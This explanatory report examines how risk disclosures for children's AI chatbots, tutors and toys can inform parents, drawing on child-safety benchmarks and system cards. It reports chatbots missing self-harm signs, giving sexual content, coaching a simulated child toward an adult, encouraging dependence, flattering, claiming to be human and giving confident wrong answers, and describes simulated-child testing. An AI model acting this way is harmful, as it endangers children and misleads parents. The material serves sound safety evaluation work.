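# Risk disclosures for consumer AI products that parents can act on

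## What parents decide and what a disclosure can do

A risk disclosure for a consumer AI product is information about the product's risks for the people who choose it or supervise its use. When the users are children, those people are mainly parents. A disclosure can be an age rating in an app store, a warning on a toy's box, a standard table of facts, a developer's technical report, or a charity's review. Companies publish some disclosures because the law requires it and others by choice, and regulators and charities add their own. Any disclosure should help a parent who reads it make some decision better than before.

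### Four kinds of product, five decisions

A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot built for a broad public and also used by children. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI, keeps up a relationship with its user over many conversations, often in the role of a friend or a fictional character. A tutor helps with schoolwork, and some, such as Khanmigo from the US education charity Khan Academy, can coach a pupil through a problem without giving the answer. An AI toy is a doll, soft animal or robot with a chatbot inside. The operator is the company that offers any of these products to the public. It may not have made the AI model that runs the product.

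These kinds of product overlap in use. Many children confide in general assistants, and one told surveyors that "ChatGPT is my friend". A children's version is not necessarily safer. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, gives Gemini's under-13 version the same "high" risk rating as ChatGPT, and rates AI toys "unacceptable".

Parents have to decide whether to allow a consumer AI product, from what age, with which settings, how closely to supervise its use, and when to stop it. The first two decisions usually come before a child starts using the product. The last may come a year later, so a disclosure that parents can find only at purchase doesn't help with that decision.

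The main parental settings, described in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (Alzahrani and Sharma, 2026), assume that the child has a separate account. On ChatGPT, a parent can link their account to a teenager's (minimum age 13), switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. Children under 13 use Gemini through Google's Family Link controls. But in a study of Saudi families based on 31 interviews and on social media posts, Alzahrani and Sharma found people sharing one paid account within a family, or even with strangers, to save money. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but advice to "turn on teen settings" does not help families who share an account.

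The worked examples from here on use an invented product, the example tutor, which is a homework chatbot for 11- to 13-year-olds. Every figure about it is also invented.

### What children use and what parents know of it

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% used it and 17% used it daily. In the European Union, 72% of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 had used generative AI in the previous month, according to an EU Kids Online study cited in *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026). Fun and schoolwork are the most common purposes, but 57% of the US children who used AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

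Figures for companion chatbots vary far more. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* describes a 2025 survey in which 72% of US 13- to 17-year-olds had interacted with one and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that only 11% of AI users aged 8 to 17 had used AI as a companion. The samples differ in country and age, and any such count depends on whether it includes long chats with general assistants. None of these surveys covers children under eight, so they leave out the youngest owners of AI toys.

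How much parents know is harder to establish. The 2026 US census questioned children, and 44% said that no parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely, including 34% of daily users. An older Common Sense Media survey also questioned parents, and NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight* reports that 37% of parents whose teenagers used AI were aware of it. Awareness has probably risen since then, as use has spread.

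Parents who know that their child uses a chatbot may still not know when something goes wrong. Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult the last time it happened, so a parent who waits for a complaint will often hear nothing. Parents also can't change the settings for some of this use, since 44% of children who use AI do so on a school computer or tablet.

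### Children pass over the products made for them

Disclosures for children's products have limited reach because most children mainly use other AI tools. In the census, 40% of children named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used most, 24% named one of Google's, and 4% named an educational tool. The pattern is similar for schoolwork, where AI tutors ought to do best. In Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), which covers 1,017 US teenagers, 68% of those who used AI for schoolwork used multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 14% used tutors.

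Hallitschke and colleagues call this "protective-design pre-emption", in which children form habits with general assistants before a protected alternative arrives and then keep using them. They propose five causes: late launch, habit, ease of access, usefulness and the example of friends. Ease of access may matter most for disclosure. General assistants are often free and need no download, and some are built into apps a child already has, such as WhatsApp or Snapchat. Khanmigo requires a paid subscription for children. So a parent sees a checkout page, and perhaps a disclosure, for the product with more safeguards, but may see neither when a child uses a general assistant.

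*Open Problem* sets out a hypothesis and offers no new data. It attributes to the census a finding that more than half of children provided with a child-centred platform mostly use others, but the census reports no such figure. Trials provide better evidence on what children do with a tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who could use Khanmigo during daily maths practice. Nearly all (96%) tried it, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with younger children. Nearly half of those who had an AI literacy platform without a human tutor beside them never used it, even though time was set aside for it.

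Low use of a tutor does not prove that a child went elsewhere. Estonia offers a more direct comparison, though among older students. Its national AI Leap programme built a learning app for upper secondary schools. Apolitical's *AI Leap* says the app can detect signs of trouble in a conversation and refer the student to help within the country. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reports that the developers found before launch that students did not want to use it. Hallitschke and colleagues report that after the first year students still used other platforms more often, and commonly complained about how many questions the app asked.

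*Open Problem* also cites a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Those who practised with a hint-giving tutor did not differ significantly from that control group. The child probably uses a general assistant already, so a parent weighing the example tutor is seldom choosing between the tutor and no AI. It is more useful to compare the tutor with that assistant, but a disclosure that describes only the tutor omits this comparison.

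### From seeing to acting

Six conditions must hold before a disclosure changes anything for a child. Most of them come from research on "targeted transparency", laws that make organisations publish facts in order to change behaviour. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight such systems in the United States and described an "action cycle" in which new information reaches users, users notice it and act, and the disclosing organisation notices their actions and responds. For parents, the chain is as follows.

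1. The parent sees the disclosure, at a time and place where a choice is open. Fung and colleagues point out that US school report cards are not on show in estate agents' offices, where families choose a school district.
2. The parent understands it. Most US shoppers, they write, do not know what "calorie" or "carbohydrate" means on a food label.
3. The parent believes it. The action cycle has no separate step for belief, but its authors note that much depends on whether people trust the organisation behind a rating.
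4. It bears on a decision the parent faces and cares about.
5. An action is open. Labels on hazardous substances at work have had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to choose from and little power to change conditions.
6. The company has reason to respond, because it notices what parents do and stands to lose money or reputation.

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so losses multiply. Suppose that 1,000 parents sign up for the example tutor (all figures invented). Half see the disclosure, 70% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it, half of those find it relevant to a decision, and half of those find a setting they can change. That leaves 70 parents. Rewording the text so that everyone who sees it understands it would raise the number to 100. Moving the original text to a sign-up screen that every parent sees would instead raise it to 140.

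Fung and colleagues contrast the success of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County with the failure of state rules on disclosing medical errors in hospitals. Since 1997, restaurants in the county have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. Diners saw the grade at the door and could go elsewhere. Medical errors were hard to define and often had few witnesses, and patients kept relying on their doctors and families when they chose a hospital.

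Chatbots resemble both restaurants and medical care. Switching apps can be as easy as switching restaurants, but a chatbot's failures happen in private, as medical errors do, and experts can disagree about what counts as a failure. A letter grade for a chatbot would need an inspection that people trust as much as they trust a restaurant inspector's count of rodent droppings.

Fung and colleagues also distinguish between disclosures that change behaviour and disclosures that achieve their aim. If shoppers use food labels to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a parent might read about the example tutor's faults and cancel it, and the child might then go back to a general assistant with fewer safeguards.

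### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the chain almost never holds. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they survey research on loans, medical consent, contracts and much else, and conclude that rules requiring standard disclosures chronically fail to inform people or improve their decisions. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

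Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue, in part, that disclosures give people more than they can absorb. The warning that US police read to suspects averages 96 words, and by one estimate they cite, people can probably process fewer than 75. Asking readers what they want does not help, because they ask for everything. In one large study, 76% of patients wanted to hear of any adverse effect, however rare. Yet when a Minnesota institute sent out a 16-page report card comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, consumers found it cumbersome. Even a short disclosure competes for attention with all the others a person receives, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. A parent deals with school forms, privacy notices and app permissions before reaching the example tutor's page.

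Readers may also understand a disclosure but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some research volunteers were told of a scientist's financial interest in a study as a warning, but took it as a sign that the study would be done well. Lawmakers have a strong incentive to keep adding disclosures, which cost the state little and meet little resistance. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that adding them drives out better regulation.

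The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen policies and judged the information often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant. The camps disagree about whether better design can fix the early links, seeing and understanding. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that failure is inherent in disclosure because it rests on false assumptions about how people make decisions. Fung and colleagues cite cases such as the restaurant grades, where a simple format in the right place changed what people did. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, similarly argues that the critics overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

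The critics pay less attention to the last link, the company's response, and their evidence is mostly about readers. Fung and colleagues found that companies often act before readers do. Food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, and manufacturers promised deep cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures were published. If AI companies behave the same way, a published failure rate could protect children whose parents never read it. For that to happen, journalists and rivals must be able to compare the rate with other companies' rates, and the company must care about its reputation.

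Judging by the evidence from both sides, the objections are strongest against long, general documents and weakest against a short grade or fact shown when parents are choosing a product. The objections are also aimed at legal mandates, so the criticism directed at lawmakers doesn't apply to a charity's voluntary review, though the review still competes for the same limited attention.

### Disclosure beside bans, requirements and controls

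Weil, Graham and Fung write in *Targeting Transparency* that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. A safety standard clearly requires a specific response from a company, whereas a disclosure leaves parents to decide what the facts mean and the company to decide whether to change anything. The example tutor sometimes doesn't tell a child in distress where to find help, and the table compares four ways of dealing with this fault.

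| Instrument | What it does about the fault | What a child's protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Gives parents the failure rate and a step to take | A parent reads it and acts, or the operator fixes the fault to protect its reputation |
| Parental control | Lets a parent switch off open-ended chat or receive alerts | A parent finds the setting, and the child uses that account |
| Safety requirement | Obliges the operator to make the tutor offer help | The operator complies, and someone checks |
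| Ban | Keeps children below a set age off the tutor | Enforcement works, and the child does not move to something worse |

Of the four options, only a safety requirement makes the tutor itself safer without relying on a parent or the operator's goodwill. For a fault this serious, that is a strong reason to prefer a requirement and use disclosure for the remaining risk. Teenagers can get around bans. In its schoolwork survey, Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had met a block on an AI tool on a school network or device, and 59% of those who met a block had used their own device instead.

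## Finding and measuring the failures parents need to know about

Parents can use a failure rate to see how often a product went wrong in a particular way, out of a stated number of tests. To produce one, an operator or outside assessor has to decide which failures to look for, talk to the product much as a child would, and judge its replies. The rate depends on how they do each of these.

Lists of failures come mostly from expert guidance and reported incidents. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) combines the two. Kong drew risks from five guides by three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, then searched two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving children. The 90 relevant incidents added little, because most fit categories already in the guides. The final six categories were education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy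 and relationships.

### How testers get their numbers

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and grade the reply. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 hostile prompts, rewritten to suit children aged 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's staff open accounts with a child's age and talk to the finished product. Newer benchmarks automate whole conversations, with one AI model playing the child and another grading the chatbot.

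*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with the automated method, including recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinicians wrote 106 situations that a teenager might bring to a chatbot. The simulated teenager talked for up to 20 exchanges, and the grading model applied 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations, about half with an added prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it.

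Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a situation if it failed in any of about nine variants, which differed in how open the teenager was or how willing to accept help. The 43% and 25% figures are therefore not the share of conversations in which the chatbots failed. In individual branches, the failure rate without the prompt was much lower, at 19.9% where the teenager accepted an offer of help and 23.7% where the teenager declined.

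Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) judged 27% of the outputs from three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) inappropriate for children, a widely reported figure. They used accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13, asked set questions and also played freely. Because they were partly looking for problems, the figure doesn't measure how often the toys make inappropriate remarks in ordinary play. It also doesn't help parents choose between the toys, because Common Sense Media didn't publish a rating for each one, according to WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media*.

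Common Sense Media contrasts the 27% with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. The two figures aren't comparable, because 27% is a share of outputs and 4% is a share of parents. The poll is better evidence of how little parents hear of what the toys say, since another 33% of those parents were unsure whether a toy had made such a remark.

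### Missed signs of self-harm and other distress

Chatbots respond to explicit statements of distress more reliably than to hints. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) covers AI Overview (the summary above search results) and AI Mode (a chatbot within search). Between May and July 2026, testers used accounts set to ages 11 and 15. For each feature, they identified 214 prompts that called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overview gave a referral for 58% of these prompts and AI Mode for 77%. AI Overview responded properly to 71% of explicit statements about suicide but to only about half of indirect ones, such as "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore", while AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of cases involving suicidal thoughts.

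Some chatbots write out reasoning before they reply, which gives a clue to how failures arise. Mock and colleagues found that in 30% of opening turns, the reasoning mentioned a warning sign without connecting it to any risk. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, and 14% when it did both. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was usually because the teenager had already refused help. An AI model labelled all this text, so the percentages are approximate.

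Failure rates also depend on what counts as an adequate response. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed to respond to indirect suicide risk in 52% of cases, with or without the teen prompt. They failed in about 75% of cases involving recent self-harm, but the criterion for those cases requires a chatbot to check for both injury and suicidal intent. A response that only gives a hotline number could pass Common Sense Media's test but fail this criterion.

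Chatbots sometimes refer users to helplines that no longer work. Both Google features at times recommended an eating-disorder helpline that has been out of service since 2023. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a test of 11 apps by a child-safety benchmarking project, found that Meta AI also gave an out-of-service hotline to a simulated teenager with anorexia. Companies can prevent this by calling the numbers their chatbots recommend.

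Google disputes Common Sense Media's findings. A spokesperson told Axios that the queries were contrived and that the company could not reproduce the results (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026). Common Sense Media replies that it is dangerous in itself for answers to vary from one search to the next. Google's objection has some force against the overall percentages, which depend on the mix of prompts the testers chose, but less against the gap between AI Overview and AI Mode, because the testers used the same test plan for both. Common Sense Media takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it says funders have no part in testing or scoring.

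Parents would usually not notice these failures, because the child receives an ordinary, friendly answer. Alerts reveal only some of them. When a tester with a stated age of 8 made several statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the exchange for the parent. It then gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without alerting the parent.

### Sexual and romantic talk

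Companion chatbots play characters, and many of their users want romance. A filter has to detect when the user is a child and work in every mode of the product. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* (2025) reports that, in text chats, the service refused many sexual prompts from accounts modelled on teenagers, though testers still got some through. In voice mode, the safeguards seemed to be absent for some testers, including one who had stated an age of 14. The published summary of this April 2025 assessment gives examples but no failure rate.

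Toys have failed in the same way. The National (2025) reports that when PIRG, a US consumer group, tested a plush bear called Kumma, the toy discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations longer than ten minutes. Its maker, FoloToy, changed the toy after a safety audit.

Results for general assistants are more encouraging. Across about 500 prompts on crushes, loneliness and attachment, both Google search features declined romance and directed the tester towards people. In *SAFE-Teen*, the failure rate on the romantic and sexual boundary fell from 26% to 5% when the chatbot had the teen prompt.

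A chatbot can stay within that boundary and still put a child at risk from someone else. KORA found that most of the eleven apps handled explicit mentions of sexual abuse well, but seven coached a simulated child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties. A test that only searches replies for sexual words would miss this coaching.

Parents can find sexual or romantic talk if the product keeps a record they can open. Character.AI saved voice conversations as text in the chat window. Grem and Bondu provide transcripts, although testers found words missing from the parents' version. Miko 3 doesn't provide transcripts.

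### Emotional dependence and flattery

Companion products encourage attachment through ordinary design features. They remember earlier conversations, use the child's name, can talk indefinitely and rarely disagree. When a tester whose stated age was 6 ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. Some chatbots also claim to be human. In an assessment of Meta AI, Common Sense Media (2025) found companions that said they had families and had seen the teenage user "in the hallway".

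Among the 11 apps KORA tested, the behaviour that best predicted safety was avoiding flattery, or sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and praising them whatever they say. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* describes an earlier KORA test, in which the best predictor was how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. This accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in safety scores, though graders probably reward such suggestions directly. Avoiding human-like talk had almost no relationship with the overall score. Telling parents only that a chatbot tells children it is an AI therefore gives them little information about its safety.

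Instructions to the chatbot help a good deal. In *SAFE-Teen*, the teen prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but most of the improvement was partial, and fewer than one in five replies fully met the criterion. Without the prompt, the failure rate rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager turned down help from other people, which isolated teenagers may well be the most likely to do.

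Dependence is easier for parents to see than a missed warning sign. Common Sense Media lists several signs of dependence: the child is distressed when they cannot reach the chatbot, prefers it to friends, and expects people to be as compliant as it is. A child may withdraw from friends for many other reasons, so these signs justify a conversation but do not prove the product is at fault.

### Confident wrong answers

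A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is true, so a wrong answer looks like a right one. Google's AI Mode and AI Overview answered questions about settled facts and current events correctly around 90% of the time. They did worse when a question assumed something false, such as a court ruling that never happened. AI Mode rejected the false assumption about 80% of the time. AI Overview did so about 50% of the time and sometimes invented details of the event.

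An answer that links to sources can still be unreliable. Of more than 2,100 citations that Common Sense Media checked, 29% led to user-generated material such as Reddit threads and Facebook posts. Even a good source may not support the sentence beside it, because the system blends several documents into one answer.

Failures on health questions are more serious because a child might take a chatbot's diagnosis as a reason not to see a doctor. In *SAFE-Teen*, even with the teen prompt, chatbots failed the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60% of cases and the one against diagnosing physical conditions in 66%.

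Parents may notice when an answer the product gives their child contradicts a textbook. They can also ask the same question twice and compare the answers, though matching answers can both be wrong. In the history tests, 43% of repeated, identical queries produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective.

### Homework done for the child

Common Sense Media gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half mathematics problem sets and half humanities essays, and it completed every one. The 32 models in KORA's test scored lowest in this area, with 16% for academic dishonesty, on a scale where higher is safer. Telling the models they were talking to a child raised their score in the wider category of educational integrity by 21 points, but the score remained low.

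A general assistant does what the user asks, so finishing an assignment is not a malfunction. Safety filters also tend to target overt danger. Kong tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, on 65 unsafe education prompts, mostly about cheating. Each version caught only about half of them.

The best reason to treat this as a failure comes from a high school mathematics trial cited by Hallitschke and colleagues. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their later exam scores. Unlike the benchmarks, the trial measured effects on real students. It covered only one subject, and its students were older than the example tutor's users, so the effect on those users may be larger or smaller.

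The trial also shows why parents can miss the problem. At home they see practice work, which improves. The warning sign is good homework followed by poor marks in tests taken without a device, and it may take a whole term to appear.

### Leaked recordings and chats

An operator can leak only the data it holds. AI toys send voice recordings over the internet, and operators may keep transcripts and a record of when and how the child played. Some toys listen all the time, so they also pick up family conversations. Operators may pass data to other companies, any of which could then have a breach. The National notes that Miko, in its disclaimer, warns of sharing some data with game developers and advertising partners.

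Children add to the stored data themselves. In KORA's test, ten of the eleven apps recorded a simulated child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child about sharing them.

Test conversations can't measure how often data leaks, because leaks depend on the security of the operator's servers and staff, which testers can't judge from the chatbot's replies. A disclosure can instead state what data the operator stores, for how long, who else receives it and whether a parent can delete it. Parents will rarely notice a leak themselves, so they depend on the operator to tell them.

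### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Several of these failures become more likely as a conversation goes on. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford psychiatrists. The chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies to single clear prompts, but in longer exchanges, where symptoms emerged gradually, they lost track of earlier signs and followed side topics. All four have since moved to newer models.

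*SAFE-Teen* isolates the effect of a child's persistence on the failure rate. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued one copy with a teenager who accepted it and another with a teenager who pressed on. Without the teen prompt, pressing raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points.

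A longer conversation can also help a product spot risk, if the product uses what came earlier. After searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked Google about a red mark on the knuckles. AI Overview, which treats each search separately, suggested eczema. AI Mode identified a possible sign of habitual vomiting and urged emergency care. When a child opens a new chat, the product may not take the earlier one into account. Axios describes a March 2026 assessment in which testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts to Claude in one chat and could still get information about harmful substances in another.

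An operator that tests only short exchanges should say so beside its failure rate, because parents can see how long a child spends with a product even when they cannot read the conversation.

### What simulated children and single prompts leave out

Adults write most test prompts or have a model write them. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that these prompts often sound like adults trying to trick a chatbot. A real child may misspell the important word, change the subject or hint at a problem for a week. Four clinicians rated the simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest, but no teenagers checked it. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark for ages 7 to 11, also uses a model to play the child in its longer conversations. The toy testers used no account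 with an age below 6, although companies market such toys for children as young as 3.

Many benchmarks count a refusal as a safe reply, which can be a mistake. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, and showed them chatbot replies to children in trouble. Some replies that looked appropriate could still do harm. A refusal may further discourage a child who is already reluctant to seek help. The practitioners preferred replies that asked about the situation, explained the risk and led the child to a trusted person. For the example tutor, "I can't discuss that" should therefore count as a failure when a child mentions self-harm.

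Tests that use single prompts also miss risk that builds up over time. *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark of single messages, acknowledges this limit. Testing over twenty exchanges is better, but it cannot show an attachment that forms over months.

A test of a model may not show how an app built on it behaves. Mock and colleagues connected to the models directly and had to approximate the instructions that companies use for young users, since many of these are secret. Such instructions can make a large difference. Herlin reports that all 32 models did better when told that the user was a child, by 26 points on average. Tests that leave out this information may therefore make a product look worse than it is on a child's account, while tests that include it may make the product look better than it is for a child using a parent's account. Even on a child's account, a product may not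 adjust its answers to the child's age. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference in how Google's system treated accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and no sign that its answers about drugs and alcohol were adjusted for age.

A bad reply also does not necessarily harm a child. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. They found that researchers had evaluated few of the proposed safeguards and had often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. A disclosure can report how often the example tutor omits a pointer to help, but there is no basis for reporting how many children suffer as a result.

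### Results for the example tutor

All figures for the example tutor are invented. Its operator runs 600 test conversations in which a simulated child mentions self-harm, and in 18 of them (3%) the tutor doesn't point the child to help. The 95% interval for this failure rate, which allows for chance variation between sets of conversations, runs from about 1.9% to 4.7%. Common Sense Media expects products to give the right referral at least 95% of the time. The tutor does so 97% of the time, and it would still just meet that threshold if its true failure rate were 4.7%.

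The interval doesn't account for a badly designed test. Suppose half the 600 conversations contained explicit statements, half contained hints, and all 18 failures followed hints. The failure rate for hints would then be 6%, twice the overall rate of 3%. Grading errors also matter when failures are rare. An AI grader that wrongly failed 2% of good replies would produce about 12 false failures. Someone qualified should read all 18 failed conversations, and a sample of the passes in case the grader missed any failures.

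In a separate set of 300 tests, the tutor produces no sexual content, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a lower one is quite possible. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

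The rule of thumb fails for very small samples, but the same reasoning applies. KORA tests each app with four conversations per risk. If an app passes all four, its true failure rate for that risk could still be about 50%. KORA's 104 conversations per app are enough for an overall grade, but not for a separate failure rate for each risk.

Parents need to know what a failure rate means for a child over time, which depends on how much the child uses the product. The tutor gets 1 answer in 50 wrong. If errors are independent, a child who asks 80 questions in a month has about an 80% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98^80), and a child who asks 20 has about a 33% chance. In practice errors cluster, because a tutor that is weak on fractions will make several mistakes with a child who is studying fractions and perhaps none with another child. Children who ask 80 questions a month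 still get an average of 1.6 wrong answers, but fewer of them get any.

The 3% for self-harm needs a different calculation, because most children will never raise the subject. Suppose 10,000 children use the tutor and 50 conversations a month mention self-harm. On average, 1.5 of those conversations will contain no pointer to help, or about 18 a year. Averaging over all users makes the risk look negligible, at 0.015% a month. The disclosure should instead give the 3% figure, because that is the risk a child faces each time they mention self-harm.

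### Which failures to put in the disclosure

An operator that tests thoroughly will find more failures than any parent will read about. It can narrow the list by considering how severe the harm could be, how often children meet the failure, and whether a parent can do anything about it. Some ratings are already based on the first two. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* explains that Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating of the chatbots meant that harm was too likely and its consequences too serious.

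Disclosures should rank failures by severity first. Multiplying severity by frequency would rank a rare but possibly fatal failure below a common nuisance. Disclosures should include any failure found in testing that could contribute to death, sexual exploitation or other lasting harm, however rare it is. Among less serious failures, those that most children will encounter within a month should take priority.

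Where a fault is disclosed depends on whether parents can act on it. A minor fault that they can do nothing about belongs in a technical document. A severe fault belongs in the disclosure for parents even when no setting reduces it, because they can still decide not to allow the product. The operator should also try to fix such a fault before writing about it.

| Example tutor (figures invented) | Severity | Frequency | What a parent can do | Place in the disclosure |
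|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pointer to help after a mention of self-harm | Could contribute to a death | 3% of such conversations | Agree with the child whom to turn to; switch on alerts | First |
| Wrong answers | Usually minor | About 80% chance of at least one in 80 questions | Have the child check answers against the textbook | Second |
| Sexual content | Severe | None in 300 tests; the true rate could be up to about 1% | Look at the chat history | One line giving the result and its limit |
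| Long-winded explanations | Trivial | Common | Nothing useful | Leave out |

The line about sexual content is the hardest to justify, because the tests found no failures. But many parents will worry about it, and without the line they would have to guess. Saying "no sexual content" would overstate the result, because 300 tests cannot rule it out.

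## Model cards and system cards as a source for families

An operator that builds on another company's AI model can draw on the developer's published documents as well as its own tests. A model card describes how the developer tested the model and where it falls short. A system card does the same for a model together with its safeguards, though companies use the two names loosely. Few parents will read these cards, but the cards can contain results about young users that are found nowhere else, because developers can take test cases from real conversations with their chatbots, which outside testers can't see.

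### From two pages to 319

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a one- to two-page record released with a model. Developers would state what the model was and was not intended for, what data they had used and what limits they knew of. They would also break down test results by group, for example by age and sex, so that a good average could not hide poor results for one group.

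Many models at that time did a single job, such as detecting a smile in a photograph. A chatbot takes on almost any task, and its behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and filters around it, so developers began to publish system cards. These have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Little of this material concerns families. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the tests for unsafe content, such as sexual material or replies about self-harm, take up about four pages, while the tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, take up more than forty.

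Developers also give little detail in some parts of a card. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The study found that developers tended to fill in the training details and neglect the test results, which are the part an adviser to parents would want.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about minors

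A card can mention minors without covering how a chatbot responds to them. In its July 2026 card, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model a score of 0.973 for "sexual/minors". The category appears to concern sexual material about children, whoever asks for it, so the score doesn't show how ChatGPT answers a 14-year-old.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT, included the first separate tests for users under 18. The scores measure how often the model's replies met OpenAI's standards for teenagers, so a score of 1 would mean no failures.

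| Category | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

OpenAI reports these results as rates, which are more informative than a simple "pass", and in several categories it applied stricter standards than it does for adults. But one score covers everyone under 18, so a parent can't see whether the model does worse with 13-year-olds than with 17-year-olds.

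The same release did less well on self-harm in a different test, in which OpenAI ran longer conversations with a simulated user, not specifically a teenager, who adapts to what the model writes. The self-harm score fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for Sol, a statistically significant drop. This test counts every reply, so about one in ten of Sol's replies broke the rules. OpenAI adds that the cases are deliberately hard and that it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Even so, a parent who saw only the teen score would think that the update had slightly improved how the model handles self-harm.

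OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the teen tests for the next model, which the company ran with its protections for under-18s switched on. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page about the same model, summarizes these results in one sentence, stating that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently". Parents are more likely to finish this page, but it is less useful to them because it gives no figures.

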